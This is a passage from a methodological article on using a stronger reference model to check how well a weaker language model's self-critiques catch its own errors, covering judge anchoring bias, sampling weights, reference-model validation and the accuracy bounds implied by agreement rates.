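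The effect on the agreement rate is easy to work out. Suppose the two models would agree on a share *p* of items if they judged separately. The reference model then sees the self-critiques and gives way on a share *d* of the items where it would have disagreed. The agreement rate becomes

*p* + *d*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 70% and *d* is 40%, agreement rises to 82%, although the weaker model's verdicts have not changed. All the extra matches come from items where the reference model would have objected, which are the items the check was meant to find.

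*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an earlier score shifts a judge's score. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, they saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers chose the prior score at random from scores below 4, so it contained no information about the text. Repeated runs produced 185,271 valid judgments.

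Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the false history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. The effect also varied by task, averaging 0.34 points for factual questions but only 0.05 for code review.

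These figures measure the effect of all the added text, including the attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect. Twenty texts is also a small set, even with repeated readings. A second experiment, on industry data, was closer to a check on self-critiques. The judge chose a category from a prompt that included an earlier label, and human labels served as the ground truth. Wrong earlier labels prevented 48% of error corrections and flipped 10.18% of correct judgments. If self-critiques swayed a reference model at the first rate, 80% agreement would rise to about 90%; at the second, it would rise to about 82%.

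Asking the judge to be careful does not reliably solve the problem. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier information reduced the total effect, though the warning did improve accuracy on the industry data. The 2026 study *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether judges notice outdated documents and had a more mixed result. Judges missed errors when they had an accompanying record to rely on. Telling them that the record was incomplete led some judges to catch most of these errors again, but their false alarms also returned. These judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

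*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that deliberately false labels barely influenced judges under a basic prompt, but that Qwen2.5-7B followed them almost every time under another prompt. A wrong verdict in a self-critique may therefore sway a particular reference model. A researcher can test for this by reversing the verdict in a random sample of self-critiques and counting how often the reference model's verdict changes too.

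The safer default is to have the reference model judge the answer before it is shown the self-critique, and to use that verdict for the agreement rate. The prompt should also leave out the author's name, earlier scores and the weaker model's stated confidence. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the effect of names by having four models rate the same texts with no author given, with the real author named and with a false author named.

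A blinded reference model, which doesn't see the self-critique, may miss an error that the weaker model caught because it has no named fault to check. A second step can address this. After the reference model has recorded its verdict, it is shown the alleged faults one at a time and judges whether each is real. If its verdict changes, either the weaker model has identified a real error or the reference model has accepted a false criticism. A person should review those items, which will usually be far fewer than the full sample.

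### How many of the answers should be wrong

If the weaker model gets 90% of questions right, a random sample of 200 answers will contain about 20 wrong ones, which is too few to measure how often the model catches its mistakes. At 98%, the sample will contain about four. Evaluators can fix this by sampling right and wrong answers separately, then weighting the results to reflect the natural mix.

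Suppose the researcher takes 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones from this model. The model accepts 95 of the right answers and rejects 40 of the wrong ones. Right answers make up 90% of the natural mix but only 50% of this sample, so each right answer counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 items and each wrong answer as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| | Balanced sample | Natural mix, per 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95 | 171 |
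| Right answers rejected | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 40 | 8 |
| **Accuracy of the verdicts** | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| **Share of rejections that are justified** | 89% | 47% |

Sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 40% in both columns because the weights do not alter the proportions within each group, but the other figures change a great deal. In the balanced sample a rejection is nearly always justified, but in ordinary use more than half of the rejections would be false alarms. The verdicts would be 89.5% accurate in ordinary use, while a model that accepted everything would score 90%. Davidson and colleagues recommend subtracting the score of the best constant verdict, which here leaves −0.5 points even though the model catches 40% of its errors.

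Weighting by correctness works only if the answers within each group are a random selection, and many benchmarks use answers picked for their difficulty. Luo and colleagues sampled up to 100 responses to each question and favoured the most common wrong answer, because it was more likely to fool a critic. They also preferred questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. Tang and colleagues took wrong solutions from the strongest model available and right ones from the weakest. These choices help separate strong critics from weak ones, but weighting the results by correctness can't then show how critics would perform in ordinary use. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues kept the kinds of error in their natural proportions and accepted noisier results for the rare ones.

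For a check on self-critique, all the answers have to come from the weaker model. The researcher can run that model on a large pool of questions, mark its answers with a key or a program test, and draw at random from the right and wrong ones. If wrong answers are still scarce, it is better to use a larger pool than harder questions, because harder questions would change the kind of mistake as well as the number.

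Often there is no answer key. The researcher can then have the reference model judge the whole pool blind, sample separately from the answers it accepts and rejects, and weight the results by each group's share of the pool. This brings in more wrong answers, but the accepted group will still contain errors that the reference model missed, so the two groups can't be treated as the truly right and wrong answers. The researcher should not sample only the answers that the weaker model rejected, because this leaves out every error that the weaker model overlooked. Marro and colleagues' main experiment had this limitation.

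### Rules for ties, refusals and "unsure"

Some items will not get a clear verdict from both models. If researchers decide how to handle these items after seeing the results, they can easily choose the rule that gives the best agreement rate. Suppose 100 items include 80 matches, 10 mismatches and 10 where one model is unsure. The agreement rate is 80% if the unsure items count as mismatches and 89% if they are dropped.

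Forcing a yes or no can also produce an arbitrary result. In Raad and colleagues' study, human labelers marked responses as "partially aligned" if they upheld a right in some ways and undermined it in others. The researchers left these responses out of the main test, then had the judges classify 711 of them as aligned or misaligned. Given the same instructions, ChatGPT classified 62.3% as misaligned, while Fanar classified 90.8% as aligned. Agreement on items like these depends mainly on how lenient the two judges are.

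Refusals are more serious because they are rarely random. In Raad and colleagues' first test, Fanar's safety filter blocked about a third of the judging requests, including 63% of the responses that humans had labelled misaligned and 22% of those labelled aligned. Fanar caught 32% of the misaligned responses it did judge, or 12% of all misaligned responses if refusals count as misses. The weaker model may also refuse to answer the original question, which leaves nothing to criticise. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano declined most questions on subjects it knew little about, but did not decline as readily when asked to verify an answer.

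Repeated judgments of the same item also need a rule for combining them. Kong and colleagues trained their own proof checker, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 held-out proofs, this rule raised specificity from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered sensitivity from 81.4% to 79.4%. A majority vote over the same runs would have been more lenient, so switching rules could have changed the agreement rate even with both models unchanged.

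A workable set of rules would be the following:

- The instructions define how serious a fault must be to make an answer incorrect. Of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected in Kong and colleagues' test, it rejected 94 because it was too strict, often over notation or a conventional omission.
- Both models may reply "unsure". These replies get their own row and column in the table of verdicts, and count as non-matches in the main agreement rate. A second rate leaves them out.
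- If a model refuses or gives an unreadable reply, the researcher repeats the request once with the same prompt. A second failure goes in the table as a refusal, with separate counts for right and wrong answers where the truth is known.
- Each model judges each item the same number of times, and the majority verdict stands. An even split counts as "unsure".

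## Testing whether the reference model is good enough for these items

A model that is stronger in general can still be a poor judge of a particular set of questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people mark six models' answers to two sets of questions. On 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the chatbot test in Zheng and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B got 85% right and GPT-4o got 75%. On 160 business and finance questions, GPT-4o got 68% right and Llama got 46%. A researcher who used the first result to choose between these two models as a reference for the finance questions would have picked Llama, which got most of them wrong.

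Before the main check, the researcher should therefore test the candidate on the items themselves, or on a *calibration set* of similar items with trusted labels. The test should check whether the model can answer the questions, gives the same verdict when asked again, agrees with qualified people, and abstains when it doesn't know.

### Can it answer the questions itself?

Krumdick and colleagues measured how a model's ability to judge answers depends on its ability to answer the questions itself. They collected 1,200 answers from the six models. Every question had a reference answer that people had written or corrected, and three analysts with finance degrees used it to mark each answer. An answer with any wrong part counted as wrong. After the researchers removed answers without a clear majority verdict, 1,036 remained.

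Five of the models then judged these answers one at a time, taking the majority of five runs as the verdict. They judged with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
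|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. The fifth, Yi 1.5 34B, agreed poorly with the analysts whether or not it had answered correctly. The gap mostly disappeared when the judges had the human-written answer, so agreement was probably lower because they lacked the correct answer, rather than because these responses were hard for anyone to mark.

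An overall figure can hide the problem completely. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa on all the questions was 0.48, higher than in either group. This is possible because the pooled kappa also rises when a judge accepts more answers to easy questions than to hard ones.

A reference model's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on the questions it can't answer itself. This matters a great deal when checking self-critiques, because questions that are hard for the reference model are usually hard for the weaker model too. Suppose the reference model can answer 180 of 200 questions. It judges answers to those 180 with 95% accuracy and answers to the other 20 with only 55% accuracy, so its overall accuracy is 91%. If the weaker model gets 40 questions wrong and 18 of them are among those 20, the reference model's verdicts are only slightly better than chance on nearly half of the errors that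 the self-critiques were supposed to catch.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, seem to contradict Krumdick and colleagues. They had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks, then mark three weaker models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect. Models that answered better tended to judge better, and every judge had a higher F1 on questions it had answered correctly. But the share of answers the judges marked correct was, on average, between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. A judge that accepts too many answers gets a good F1 when most of the answers are right, as they usually are for easy questions.

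To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. Let *G* be 1 if the judge answered the question correctly, *J* be 1 if it judged the weaker model's answer correctly, and *A* be 1 if that answer was right. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of these, the correlation of *G* and *J* with *A* held fixed is

*r*(*GJ*|*A*) = [*r*(*GJ*) − *r*(*GA*) *r*(*JA*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*GA*)²)(1 − *r*(*JA*)²)].

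For 11 judges on three sets of questions, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

That conclusion is too strong. All 33 correlations were positive, and a weak correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can still mean a large difference in error rates. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions, and it misjudges 10% of answers to those questions but 30% of answers to the rest. Its error rate is three times as high on questions it can't answer, yet the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly is only 0.23. The difference in error rates matters more than the correlation when choosing a reference model.

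Still, Lin and colleagues' results show that a model that can solve a problem may fail to use that ability when it judges someone else's answer, as GPT-4 did on Zheng and colleagues' maths questions. When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer for comparison, 22 of the 33 correlations rose above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this improved the verdicts of judges that had answered more than half of the questions correctly. But a wrong answer can mislead the judge. When Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between a right and a wrong answer, using its own answer as a reference raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer. On questions it couldn't answer, kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.14, though that drop is within the margin of error.

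Answering the questions is therefore a good screening test. A model that fails should not judge those items without help, and passing does not remove the need to test how well it judges. The researcher should have the candidate answer each calibration question before it sees the weaker model's answer, then report the accuracy of its verdicts separately for the questions it got right and wrong. For items without an answer key, the researcher can have the candidate answer several times. If its answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and a person should review the item.

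### Supplying a reference answer

A model that fails the screening test may still be usable if somebody gives it the right answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested models on obscure facts for which reliable sources give two different values, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth (26 or 27 August 1910). GPT-5.6 Sol recalled both values for only 45% of the questions. But when it had the verified values and judged four models' answers, it agreed with human annotators on 90–93% of the answers (kappa 0.82–0.88).

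A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, the small Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when it judged single answers using human-written references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o using references it had written itself. When the judges compared pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

The references have to be right, though. GPT-4 had written the ones that came with the MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The formula gives

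½ |0(1 − 3) + (−1)(3 − 0) + 3(0 − 1)| = ½ |−3 − 3| = 3.

GPT-4 wrote +3 instead of the first −3. It got an area of 0 and concluded that there was no triangle. A judge that relied on this reference would reject every correct answer.

On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Kappa was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct. Human-written answers did slightly better, at 0.69, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may therefore only need to check a model's answers instead of writing their own, which could save a lot of time, since each of the finance questions had taken about an hour to create.

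The prompt should also explain what the reference is for. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models reference answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of them. The models chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared these choices with people's.

| What the judges received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
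| A basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| The researchers' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| A reference the judge had written | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference, with little guidance on using it | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's reference, with detailed guidance | 79.1% |

The detailed prompt told judges to check the facts in each response against the reference and to penalise content beyond it. Penalising extra content would be a mistake in a check on correctness, because a correct answer can include more than the reference does. Shi and colleagues measured preferences, so the gain may be smaller in such a check. The reference model is often the strongest model available, so no better model can write its reference answers. People would have to write or verify them, and references produced this way did help stronger judges in the experiments.

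If the right answers are short enough for a program to compare, the researcher doesn't need a reference model at all.

### Does it repeat its verdicts?

Running the reference model twice on the same prompts gives a lower bound on its error rate without any labels. If the two runs disagree on 12% of the items, one of the two verdicts must be wrong each time, so at least 6% of the model's verdicts across the two runs are wrong.

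*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested repeatability on a harder task. Four OpenAI models read step-by-step records of a coding agent's work and had to name the first mistaken step in each run or reply that there was no mistake. They read 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones, including 20 runs that they read three times.

| Judge | Same reply all three times | Failed runs judged "no mistake" | Successful runs judged to contain a mistake |
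|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 of 20 | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 |

With a second coding agent, GPT-6 Astra gave the same reply all three times on 18 of 20 runs, and o3 did so on 5, the same number as in the first 20 runs. On each of the other 15 runs in that first set, o3 changed its reply, so at least one of its three replies was wrong. At least 15 of its 60 replies, or 25%, were therefore wrong. These runs averaged about 60 steps, so a judge that only has to accept or reject an answer should be more consistent.

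The GPT-6 models found a mistake in nearly every run, while GPT-5.5 and o3 had the opposite bias and overlooked about a quarter of the failures. Some of the mistakes that the GPT-6 models reported in successful runs may have been real but harmless. But a human engineer found a mistake in only one of the ten successful runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 found none. A weaker model would agree more often with a reference model that had the GPT-6 bias if it rejected sound answers, and with one that had o3's bias if it overlooked errors.

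High repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy. Shen and colleagues restarted the coding agent many times from different points in each failed run to see where its chance of success fell. At 30 of the 46 steps that GPT-6 Astra labeled as the first mistake, the chance had not fallen. Some of those steps may still have been harmless mistakes. But only 7 of the 188 replies from the four judges picked the step with the largest fall, and 3 of those 7 came from GPT-6 Astra. The true number could be somewhat higher, because the restarts often could not locate the largest fall exactly.

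A majority vote over several runs helps only on items the judge usually gets right. If each run has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority of five will be right 94% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the verdict more stable but less accurate. Adding a second model from the same family may not help much either, because related models can share errors (see the next section). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same reply on 52 of the 57 runs.

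### Does it agree with qualified people?

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, validated its judge before using it in a benchmark of 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and an average of 9.4 yes-or-no criteria for each. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and an answer that misses any of them fails.

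Three attorneys and three candidate judges marked the same 341 criteria for 45 answers. The attorneys' majority verdict served as the ground truth. The table below gives false accepts and false rejects as shares of all the criteria. The last two columns are calculated from those shares and the attorneys' pass rate of 67.7%.

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | False accepts | False rejects | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected |
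|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 10% | 15% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest kappa, but Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4. The difference in kappa is tiny for a sample of 341 criteria, and the two models agreed with the attorneys equally often. GPT-5.4's errors were more balanced, with about 1.3 false rejects for each false accept, compared with more than 3 for the other two judges, so its pass rate of 66.3% was close to the attorneys' 67.7%. Gemini's was 61.0%.

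Balance is especially important when one rejected criterion fails the whole answer. If a judge's errors were independent across criteria, GPT-5.4 would pass a perfect answer with nine criteria about 38% of the time, and Gemini would pass it about 25% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on particular answers, so fewer perfect answers would fail. GPT-5.4's overall pass-or-fail verdicts matched the attorneys' on 86.7% of the answers.

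Gemini might have been the better choice for checking self-critique. When the purpose is to see whether the weaker model catches its errors, the reference model's worst mistake is to accept a faulty answer, and Gemini accepted about half as many unmet criteria as GPT-5.4. A known bias also matters less if the researcher plans to correct for it with human labels, as a later section explains.

Drozdov and colleagues' comparison of three judges with a human baseline is unfair to the attorneys. They report that all three judges did better than the baseline because two attorneys agreed with each other only 83.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.644. But the judges' scores measure agreement with the majority of three attorneys, which is a steadier target than one attorney's opinion. With three attorneys and two possible verdicts, 83.4% agreement between pairs means that all three agreed on about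 75% of the criteria. An attorney would then have matched the majority about 92% of the time, more often than any of the judges. That figure overstates how well the attorneys did, since each one's vote counts towards the majority. It would be fairer to compare the judge with each attorney separately and check whether it agrees with them as often as they agree with one another.

They also looked for favouritism and found that each judge agreed with the attorneys least on answers from its own company's models. They take this as evidence that the judges were not lenient towards their own family, but low agreement could come from accepting too much as well as from rejecting too much. Counting the false accepts for each family would show whether the judges were lenient. Krumdick and colleagues made this comparison and found that, on average, their judges accepted wrong answers more often when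 they had written the answers themselves. This is a good reason to choose a reference model from a different family than the weaker model, or at least to count false accepts separately.

Good agreement on one task also does not qualify a model for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave fully correct answers to only 20.8% of the legal questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.5%, yet they were about equally good as judges. When judging, they had the attorneys' criteria, which listed what a correct answer must contain. Without such a list, either model might do much worse. The people in a validation study therefore need to mark the same kind of item as the reference model will, using the same instructions and without seeing its verdicts first.

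### Does it abstain when it doesn't know?

When the reference model can't reliably judge an answer, "unsure" is a more useful verdict than a guess. Suppose it judges 80 of 100 items correctly and guesses on the other 20. About 10 guesses will be right by luck, so its verdicts will be about 90% accurate, but the researcher won't be able to tell which ones were guesses. If it marks those 20 items "unsure" instead, the researcher gets 80 correct verdicts and 20 items to pass to a person.

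Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models difficult factual questions and publishes a "hallucination rate". *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains that this rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. In the firm's tests that October and November, the rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

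Suppose two models both answer 60% of the questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, gives wrong answers to 23.6% of all the questions, so about 72% of the answers it gives are right. The second, with a rate of 4%, gives wrong answers to 1.6% of all the questions, so about 97% of the answers it gives are right.

A general ranking barely reflects a model's hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the rate a weight of 5% in the overall index, so the difference between 4% and 59% moves a model's score by less than three points. A reference model needs to know most of the answers and abstain on the rest, so a low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declines almost everything it is asked. Claude Fable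 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

These rates are for factual questions, and a model that declines to answer a question might still guess when it has to judge an answer. To check for this with the calibration set, the researcher allows "unsure" as a verdict and divides the number of wrong verdicts by the number of wrong and unsure ones. This underestimates guessing, because about half of all guesses between "correct" and "incorrect" will be right. So it helps to add a few questions that nobody could answer, for example by removing a number that the solution depends on. Any firm verdict on a numerical answer to such a question must be a guess.

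### Fixing the setup and repeating the tests

These test results apply only to the setup that produced them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that, after revising some of the scores in its launch post for the Astra model, OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. A change that small can matter if the check needs to distinguish an 88% agreement rate from a 91% one.

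The effort setting can matter even more. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made their judgments about 10 percentage points more accurate. It also raised the consistency of their verdicts from about 85% to 91% when the researchers reversed the order of the responses or added irrelevant claims, such as that "90% of people" preferred one of them. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed the recall of four other models by less than half a point.

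The researcher should record the dated version of the reference model, because a product name may later point to a different model. They should also record the full prompt, the effort setting, the temperature, any tools, the number of runs and the rule for combining them, and keep all of these the same for the calibration set and the main check. If the provider withdraws or updates the model partway through, the researcher should rerun all the items on the new version. Otherwise, a change in the agreement rate could come from either the reference model or the weaker model.

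When a stronger model appears, the check is easy to repeat on the saved questions, answers and self-critiques. The new model should first go through the same tests as the old one, because a newer judge can be better in one respect and worse in another. GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent than o3, but it found mistakes in more than twice as many successful runs. If the new model passes, people can label the items on which the two models' verdicts differ. One of the models is wrong on each of those items, so labeling a few of them is more useful for deciding which model to trust than labeling the same number from across the whole set.

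## What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

If two yes-or-no verdicts on the same answer differ, exactly one is wrong, but if they match, both may be right or both may be wrong. The agreement rate includes both kinds of match, so to calculate the weaker model's accuracy from it, a researcher also needs to know how accurate the reference model is and how many of its errors the weaker model shares.

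### The range of possible accuracies

Let *a* be the agreement rate, *r* the reference model's accuracy, *c* the self-critiques' accuracy, and *d* the share of items on which both models are wrong. (The letters no longer refer to the cells of the four-cell table.) The self-critique is right on two kinds of item:

- Both models are right. Matches make up a share *a* of the items, and *d* of the items are shared errors, which leaves *a* − *d*.
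- Only the self-critique is right. The reference model is wrong on 1 − *r* of the items, and the weaker model shares *d* of those errors, which leaves 1 − *r* − *d*.

Adding the two gives

*c* = *a* + 1 − *r* − 2*d*.

In the FDA's example, two medical tests gave matching results for 211 of 220 people, and both were wrong on 7 of those 211. The older test was wrong on 15 people in total, so by the formula, the new test was right on 211 + 15 − (2 × 7) = 212 people.

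The check measures *a*, and a calibration set gives an estimate of *r*, but *d* is usually unknown. It does have limits. The models can't share more errors than the reference model makes, so *d* is at most 1 − *r*. They also can't both be right on more than a share *r* of the items, so if *a* is larger than *r*, at least *a* − *r* of the items must be shared errors. Putting the largest and smallest possible *d* into the formula gives

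*a* + *r* − 1 ≤ *c* ≤ 1 − |*a* − *r*|,

as long as *a* and *r* add up to at least 1. The width of this range is twice the reference model's error rate or twice the mismatch rate, whichever is smaller.

If the reference model is 90% accurate and agrees with 88% of the self-critiques, the self-critiques can be anywhere from 78% to 98% accurate. The table shows three ways to get 88% agreement on 400 items.

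| | No shared errors | Independent errors | All the reference model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 352 | 351 | 312 |
| Only the self-critique right | 40 | 39 | 0 |
| Only the reference model right | 8 | 9 | 48 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| **Agreement rate** | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| **Reference model's accuracy** | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Self-critiques' accuracy** | 98% | 97.5% | 78% |

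The middle column comes from assuming that the two models err independently. Then *a* = *rc* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*), and solving for *c* gives (*a* + *r* − 1) / (2*r* − 1) = 0.78 / 0.80 = 97.5%. This is close to the top of the range, so a researcher who assumes independence can overestimate the self-critiques' accuracy by a lot but underestimate it only slightly.

Now suppose the agreement rate is 95%, with the same reference model. Of the 400 items, 380 are matches and 20 are mismatches. The reference model is wrong on 40 items, and at most 20 of those can be mismatches, so the weaker model must share at least half of the reference model's errors. Independent errors could not produce this result, because even perfect self-critiques would agree with the reference model only 90% of the time. The self-critiques' accuracy is between 85% and 95%. The higher agreement rate raised the minimum from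 78% to 85% but lowered the maximum from 98% to 95%. Once agreement passes the reference model's accuracy, each additional point lowers the maximum by one point, until at 100% agreement the self-critiques are exactly as accurate as the reference model.

Self-critiques can meet the 85% minimum agreement rate without catching a single error. For example, the weaker model might get 85 of 100 answers right and accept all 100. If the reference model accepts the 85 right answers and 10 of the 15 wrong ones, its judgments are 90% accurate and agree with 95% of the self-critiques.

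The range gets wider when *r* is an estimate. If a calibration set shows only that the reference model is between 87% and 93% accurate, and the agreement rate is 88%, the self-critiques could be anywhere from 75% to 100% accurate.

To narrow the range, a researcher needs some idea of how strongly the errors go together. Score each wrong verdict 1 and each right one 0, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two models' scores. Then

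*d* = (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) + *ρ* √[*r*(1 − *r*) *c*(1 − *c*)].

Combining this with the first formula gives one value of *c* for each *ρ* in the table below, again assuming that the reference model is 90% accurate and the agreement rate is 88%.

| Error correlation | Self-critiques' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% |
| 0.2 | 93.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.6% |
| 0.6 | 79.3% |

Agreement of 95% would require a correlation of at least 0.69. That would be unusually high for two different models, so a researcher who gets this result should first check whether the reference model was given the self-critiques, or whether the estimate of that model's accuracy is too low.

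### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, which make it easy to see whether two models picked the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers behind two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same answer on questions both got wrong.

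When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was above chance for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, picked the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

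More accurate models had more errors in common. The regression for Helm predicts 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, a shared company adds 7 points and a shared architecture adds 8. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated too, though such ratings are partly a matter of opinion.

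Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may tend to choose wrong options that are closer to the truth. This hardly matters for a check on self-critique, since a reference model that is likely to choose a wrong answer itself may also accept it from another model, whatever the reason. Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger part of the few that accurate models get "wrong", which could explain some of the rise in agreement on wrong answers as accuracy increases.

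Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, which marked another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

In a small example of this overrating, a judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, a weaker model gets 60 right, and both are right on 55. The weaker model is then right alone on 5, and both are wrong on 15. If they pick the same wrong option on 60% of those 15, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, so it counts 64 correct answers instead of 60. If they matched at the chance rate of one third, it would accept 5 wrong answers, and its two kinds of error would cancel out. In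 the 60% case, if the weaker model's self-critiques approve the 9 wrong answers, the check will count those missed errors as successes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity between two models that accounts for their accuracy. Raw agreement is unsuitable because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, *error consistency*, corrects for accuracy but treats any two wrong answers as a match. Cohen's kappa distinguishes between different wrong answers, but it estimates chance agreement from how often each model picks each option, which is meaningless when option A means something different in each question.

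Their measure is called *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. The observed agreement *o* is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. For questions with *k* options, the agreement expected from independent models is

*e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. CAPA is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 0 for models that are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy, and it reaches 1 only if both models always put all their probability on the same option. If only the chosen options are known, as in the example above, *o* is 55% + 9% = 64% and *e* is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 / 3 = 50.7%, so CAPA is 0.27.

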